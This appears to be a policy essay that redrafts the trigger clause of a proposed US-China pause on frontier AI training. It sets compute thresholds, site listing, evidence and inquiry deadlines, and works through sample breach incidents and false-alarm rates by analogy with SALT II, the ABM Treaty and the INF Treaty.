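| Words | What they leave open | Earlier dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "pause" | Whether work on existing models must stop | Whether the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales were mere modernisation |
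| "frontier" | Where the frontier begins | When a missile became "strategic" under the ABM Treaty |
| "training" | Whether later methods count | Whether "currently consisting of" confined the ABM Treaty to 1972 technology |
| "unless" | Whether the pause ends at once, and who decides | Whether the United States could suspend the INF Treaty |
| "the other" | Whether a government answers for its companies | Who was responsible for the Globus II radar in Norway |
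| "develops" | Whether unfinished work counts | Whether the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar was "deployed" |
| "prepares to" | How anyone would prove an intention | Whether the long 9M729 flights could pass as naval tests |
| "superintelligence" | What it is | What counts as a "nuclear explosion" under the test ban |

The last word, "superintelligence", is the most ambiguous. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, according to CBS News. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling the leaders gathered in Shenzhen in November that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence" and that "Americans invented SI". Under that usage, China could leave the pause on its first day. If the word means AI able to destroy humanity, as in the draft treaty linked to MIRI, the two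 sides might never be able to leave.

The clause also has a structural fault that better definitions would not fix. Each party promises to stop frontier training, but only superintelligence releases the other from its promise. A rival that quietly resumed ordinary frontier training would break its promise without meeting the trigger, and the honest party would have to rely on the general law of material breach. The redraft therefore makes a breach of the pause the trigger.

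### What the parties count

The redraft has ten paragraphs, and its numbers are only illustrations. The first paragraph replaces purpose with observable features.

> 1. Neither party shall allow a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP on its territory or by its companies abroad. Each party shall list every site with power and cooling for 10,000 H100-class chips, at least 90 days before connecting the power. If one party breaks either rule, the other may act under paragraphs 8 to 10.

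Negotiators faced a similar problem with aircraft in SALT II, a treaty on long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, exempted an aircraft of a heavy-bomber type only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to satellites that showed it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and agreed to give them such features within six months of the treaty taking effect. A company could perhaps make the links between chips in a data centre for serving customers too slow for a large training run, but inspectors would have to go inside to see them.

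The 90-day rule deals with unfinished sites. SALT II also set when some unfinished weapons began to count, such as the day a submarine started sea trials. The ABM Treaty had no such rule for warning radars.

If the parties ignored purpose, they would burden large sites unrelated to frontier AI and miss dangerous work on small clusters.

> 2. A run's total is the number of chips assigned to it, multiplied by half their rated speed and by the time they spend on it. The total covers every stage of training since the pause began, including generating training data, and is summed across all sites. If a model is built from another, its total includes the earlier model's total.

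This counting rule assigns everyone a utilisation of 50 per cent, so nobody has to estimate it. It also covers repeated calculations and generated attempts, because they take up chip time. SALT II used a similar rule at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile areas, where it counted every intercontinental missile launcher as a launcher of missiles with multiple warheads. American analysts therefore did not have to determine what each silo held.

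The rule is simple because it assumes that all chips run at half speed, but this makes it inaccurate. It would overcount the computing done by a developer whose chips ran slower than that, and leave out a sixth of the computing done by one whose chips ran at 60 per cent. Work done before the pause does not count, so whoever has the better model at the start keeps the advantage.

### Exceptions and the burden of proof

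> 3. The only exceptions are for medicine, weather forecasting and safety research on models that existed when the pause began. A run under an exception shall stay below 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A party shall declare the site, the number of chips and the model ten days before the run starts, or lose the exception.

The INF Treaty shows why it can help to require notice before a party uses an exception. In the text from the Reagan Library, a party had to give at least ten days' notice of the date and place of a research booster launch. The treaty's articles did not require such notice for testing naval missiles from land, the exception that made Russia's long flights of the 9M729 look lawful.

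Words such as "medicine" make the agreement depend on purpose again, though the cap limits how much a party can gain by lying about its purpose. Each side's rival would learn something about its research from the notices. Useful work that the negotiators did not foresee would have to wait for an amendment.

> 4. If a party has not listed a site, or cannot account for the use of its chips during some period, the parties shall count those chips as training one model throughout that period. The party may rebut this with sealed chip logs or by letting inspectors examine the site.

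The INF Treaty offers a precedent here too. Under Article VII(10), a launch canister for an intermediate-range ballistic missile counted as a missile unless its owner proved otherwise "to the satisfaction of the other Party", so the suspicious side judged the proof. Paragraph 4 instead specifies in advance what proof is acceptable. It also gives the accused party a way to rebut the presumption, which MIRI's presumption about aim does not.

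The counting rule could still hurt an honest operator. If a company lost its logs for a 100,000-chip site in a fire, the rule would count the site as reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days, which could put the company over the limit. To clear itself, the company might have to show inspectors information it would much rather keep secret.

### The record and later technology

> 5. The annex of worked cases forms part of this agreement. The English and Chinese texts are equally authentic, and the annex gives each defined term in both languages. Where the texts differ, the worked cases prevail.

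The SALT II negotiators recorded that the Soviet Tupolev-95 was the aircraft Americans called the "Bear", and that the Soviet RS-18 missile was the one they called the SS-19. They also settled awkward cases by name, agreeing not to count the 177 disused American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles. They excluded the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter that resembled a heavy bomber, as long as it kept its "current configuration", and added that this decision set no precedent for future types.

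A worked example for AI might describe a company that trains a model on 40,000 chips for 40 days, then improves it on 30,000 chips for 30 days. The first stage counts as 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second as 3.9 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.08 × 10²⁶ breaches the limit, although neither stage reaches it alone.

Negotiators would need a long time to agree on enough cases for the annex, and training would continue while they talked. Delegations could also hint at their governments' plans through the cases they proposed. Lawyers might later argue that anything the annex leaves out is lawful.

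> 6. "Training" means any use of computing to change a model, or to combine models into a new one, by any current or future method. A new method counts as training until both parties agree in writing that it does not.

SALT II's definition of independently targetable warheads listed the existing ways of aiming them and then added "other devices which may be developed in the future". The ABM Treaty instead left future technology to a separate statement. The second sentence of paragraph 6 also settles what happens if the parties discuss a new method and fail to agree, which the ABM Treaty's statement did not.

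The drawback is that the parties could veto each other's inventions, including any that would make models safer. The definition also does not cover a finished model that performs better because its owner gives it more time for each answer.

> 7. The parties shall review the numbers every six months. If they do not agree on new ones, the limit in paragraph 1 falls by 40 per cent. Runs already under way may finish under the old limit.

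The 40 per cent cut matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Even if progress were slower, four failed reviews would reduce the limit to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP within two years. A government that wanted a stricter pause could get one by refusing every proposal. Leaving the limit unchanged after a failed review would favour anyone who wanted a looser one, so either rule favours somebody. Developers would also hurry to start runs just before each review.

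### Evidence, deadlines and cure

> 8. A party that suspects a breach shall name the site, the dates and the rule. It may open an inquiry on any evidence, but may end its pause only on evidence it has shown the other party, such as images, power readings, chip records, logs or inspectors' findings.

The United States withheld even the name of the 9M729 missile from the public for more than three years after formally alleging a violation. Under paragraph 8, evidence from a secret source could start an inquiry but could not justify ending the pause. Intelligence services would probably find this the hardest paragraph to accept, because a government with excellent evidence from an agent inside a laboratory might have to choose between exposing the agent and tolerating the breach.

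> 9. The party under inquiry shall halt the disputed work within 24 hours, answer in writing within three days and admit inspectors within seven. Each party shall publish its findings within 21 days.

The 21-day limit is based on the 23 days that 100,000 chips need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The three months' notice that the Vienna Convention normally requires would leave time for almost four such runs. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it would fall by about 6 per cent in 21 days, compared with a factor of 512 in six years, roughly the length of the disputes over Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729.

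Governments have accepted shorter deadlines than these. For up to three years after the INF Treaty took effect, either side could ask the other to display the missiles at a base for mobile intercontinental missiles. The other side had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles into view. *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues' comparison of verification in 31 arms control agreements, finds that the most important features are inspections that start automatically and the depth of inspectors' access. But it also suggests that governments will find deep access much harder to grant for AI than for missiles.

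Three weeks may be too short for engineers to find an innocent fault in the data. The halt also costs an honest company money, and a government could demand one simply to disrupt a competitor.

> 10. After a breach, the party responsible shall stop the run, place the model in joint custody and leave the chips idle for three times as long as the run lasted. The other party may exceed the limit once by the same amount. If the party responsible has not begun these steps within 14 days, the other party may end its pause.

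For Krasnoyarsk, Nitze and Timbie wanted the Soviet Union to remove the radar's capability and restore the lead time. The INF negotiators specified how to remove a capability. For the American Pershing II, for example, workers had to cut the launcher's chassis into two roughly equal pieces, away from any assembly joint, so that nobody could simply bolt it back together. A model can't be reliably removed in this way, because its owner may have kept a copy. Idling chips restores some of the lead time, and the allowance compensates the other side for what it cannot recover.

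The allowance weakens the pause, since every cured breach can lead to a second oversized run. A rich government might also decide that one very capable model is worth leaving chips idle.

### Three incidents

Five months into the pause, satellite pictures show a new building deep in one party's territory, with power connected and cooling for 60,000 chips. It holds no chips yet. The owner has not listed it and says it is for weather forecasting.

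The redraft makes the site's purpose irrelevant, whereas under the original clause the two governments would argue about it, as they did over Krasnoyarsk. The exception for weather forecasting covers training runs and does not excuse anyone from listing a site, and paragraph 1 counts a site before its chips arrive. The redraft therefore resolves this incident if the site is clearly above the threshold. If the site had cooling for between 9,000 and 11,000 chips, the parties would again have to measure its capacity. The incident also exposes a gap in paragraph 10, whose cure assumes that a run has happened. The drafters should add that the owner of an unlisted site must disconnect the power and wait out the 90 days it skipped. With 60,000 chips installed, the site could reach the limit in 39 days.

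The second incident is modeled on the reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty. One government's lawyers announce that companies may assemble a large model from parts, as long as each part stays under 10²⁶ FLOP. Everyone knows the facts, so the dispute is only about what the text allows. The lawyers' argument fails because paragraph 6 covers combining models and paragraph 2 adds their compute together.

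Lawyers could still find a case that the redraft does not settle. Suppose a company lets an existing model work on research problems for weeks, storing what it learns in notes that it starts from the next time. The model's parameters never change. One side could say the company has changed the model, and the other could say the company is only using it. Both readings are reasonable, and the rule on new methods does not help, because the parties would first have to agree that this is a method of training. The redraft limits this kind of dispute to cases the text does not list, but it cannot prevent a government from acting on its own reading.

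In the third incident, a laboratory gives notice of a medical training run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is lawful under paragraph 3. Six months later, another company in the same country releases a general assistant after a declared run of only 10²⁵ FLOP. The assistant performs far better than a run of that size should allow, and the rival suspects that the company started from the medical model. The United States made a similar claim about Russia, saying that the missile Russia had tested in long flights was the same one it later fired from a truck.

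If so, the assistant inherits the medical model's total, and no exception covers it. The text is clear, so the dispute is about the facts. Inspectors could compare the two models' parameters, which would probably reveal any close relation. But a company could hide the relation by training a fresh model on the medical model's answers. The accused government refuses the comparison, citing patients' privacy and trade secrets.

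Paragraph 4 does not cover a refusal of this kind. The parties could extend it to make refusal a breach, but then either government could demand to inspect the other's most valuable models merely by voicing a suspicion. The redraft removes any argument about what counts as the same model and sets a date for an answer, but it cannot make the laboratory open its files.

### How often honest sites would raise an alarm

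Suppose one government checks 40 sites in the other's territory every month, and each check has a 1 per cent chance of indicating a breach at a site that has complied. That is 480 checks a year, so the expected number of false alarms is 480 × 0.01 = 4.8. If the checks are independent, the chance of a year without any is:

0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.008

That is under 1 per cent. If every alarm ended the pause, the pause would have a 55 per cent chance of ending within two months even if the rival were entirely honest.

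Real breaches would be rare by comparison. If one happened every five years and the checks caught nine in ten, there would be 0.18 true alarms a year against 4.8 false ones, so only about one alarm in 28 would be real. An alarm should therefore lead to an inquiry before the pause can end, as it does under paragraphs 8 and 9. If the inquiry wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 100, an honest party would lose the pause by mistake about once in 21 years.

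Better sensors alone would not be enough. For a 95 per cent chance of a year without a false alarm, the error rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Analysts could also lower the error rate by ignoring weaker signals, but they would then miss more real breaches.

The assumption of independence matters because errors at a site may have a lasting cause, such as a cooling system that makes it look busier than it is. In the extreme case, 1 per cent of sites would raise a false alarm every month and the others never would. The average would still be 4.8 false alarms a year, but there would be a 67 per cent chance of none, and any that did occur would come from the same sites each month. Inspectors could examine such a site once and correct the reading, which is a good reason to keep the results of each inquiry.

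Inquiries also need a yearly limit, or a government could use them for espionage. Under the INF Treaty, each side could ask the other to open the roofs of its missile-launcher shelters six times a year. With 4.8 false alarms expected a year, six inquiries would be too few in about one year in five, and a rival could cheat once the accuser had used them up. False alarms alone would exceed a limit of twelve in fewer than one year in 500.

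### Cheating, doubt and the final decision

Careful drafting cannot stop a government that signs in bad faith from breaking the agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American companies would obey a treaty because domestic law enforces it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that a pause would help China, which is behind, by holding back the leader. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and failed to punish.

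Clearer wording does not stop cheating. The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile were both difficult cases because a government concealed what it was doing. Redrafting the trigger can only remove the excuse that the text was unclear and shorten the time before the other side may respond. How much this helps depends on detection, and Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification almost impossible. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see.

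That argument is strong against limits on how people use AI, but weaker against limits on large training runs. They also doubt that inspectors could police computing time. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues instead that inspectors working alongside staff could make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. Nobody has tested either claim against a determined state.

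Dodge and Hochberg's best evidence is about chips. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and an earlier Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Smuggled chips could fill an unlisted site, so this evidence counts against the redraft. But it also counts against Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal that the United States and its allies deny China the technology, because if governments cannot keep track of chips, export controls will let some through too.

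They also note that a party that honours a ban stops learning about the systems it has given up while a cheat keeps learning, a problem that no wording can solve.

A rival may also refuse to sign anything clear. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* attributes the undefined terms in the SALT agreements to Soviet interests in weapons then under development, rather than to accidents of negotiation. The redraft cannot prevent this, but if a delegation rejected a worked case, the disagreement would at least be known before the pause began. Such a refusal would not prove an intention to cheat, since the Americans had programmes to protect too.

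Daley points out that some doubt would remain even about an honest rival, and that politicians have to decide how much to accept. He asks how large a secret run the system must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. The redraft's answers to the first and third questions, 10²⁶ FLOP and 21 days, are political choices. Nuclear inspectors work with a comparable standard, which Panda describes as the timely detection of "significant quantities" of diverted material.

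If the parties write down the risk they accept, it is harder for either government to raise its standard later without admitting the change. Opponents could also quote the figure if the parties conceded, for example, that monitors would miss one breach in ten. Daley suggests testing such claims with agreed assumptions about how a cheat would behave, disclosed funding and independent replication. He expects this to slow the argument down, not end it. He also wants graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access, so that a government facing a doubtful case has options besides ignoring it or leaving the pause.

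Even with a redrafted trigger, someone has to decide whether its terms have been met. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, asked advocates of a pause which metric or objective the parties would have to satisfy, who would judge whether they had, and what would happen if the two sides disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces his questions.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 of the redraft define the metric for a breach, but each government still judges whether the other has met it, as under the ABM and INF treaties. The parties could add a panel of technical experts, with one member from each side and a chair drawn by lot from an agreed list, to publish a finding of fact at the end of the 21 days. They are unlikely to make that finding binding, and a government convinced that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would probably ignore it anyway. The finding would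 still help third countries see whether the evidence supported the accuser's decision to leave the pause.

If the two governments still disagree after the inquiry, the accuser may end its pause under paragraph 10, and the accused may call that a breach. The drafters could require the accuser to resume in stages, starting with a single run no larger than the one it complained about. This would limit the harm from a mistaken accusation, but it would also weaken the deterrent against cheating.

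Ball's questions also apply if every party complies with the pause. The redraft has no test for when frontier training is safe enough to resume, so the two governments would have to negotiate one separately. Ball also asked whether the governments would have to stop investors and researchers from moving to other countries, and whether the agreement should therefore include every state able to host large data centres. Paragraph 1 covers a party's companies abroad, but not a foreign company that hires their engineers and builds in a third country. A definition agreed by two governments could not bind that country.
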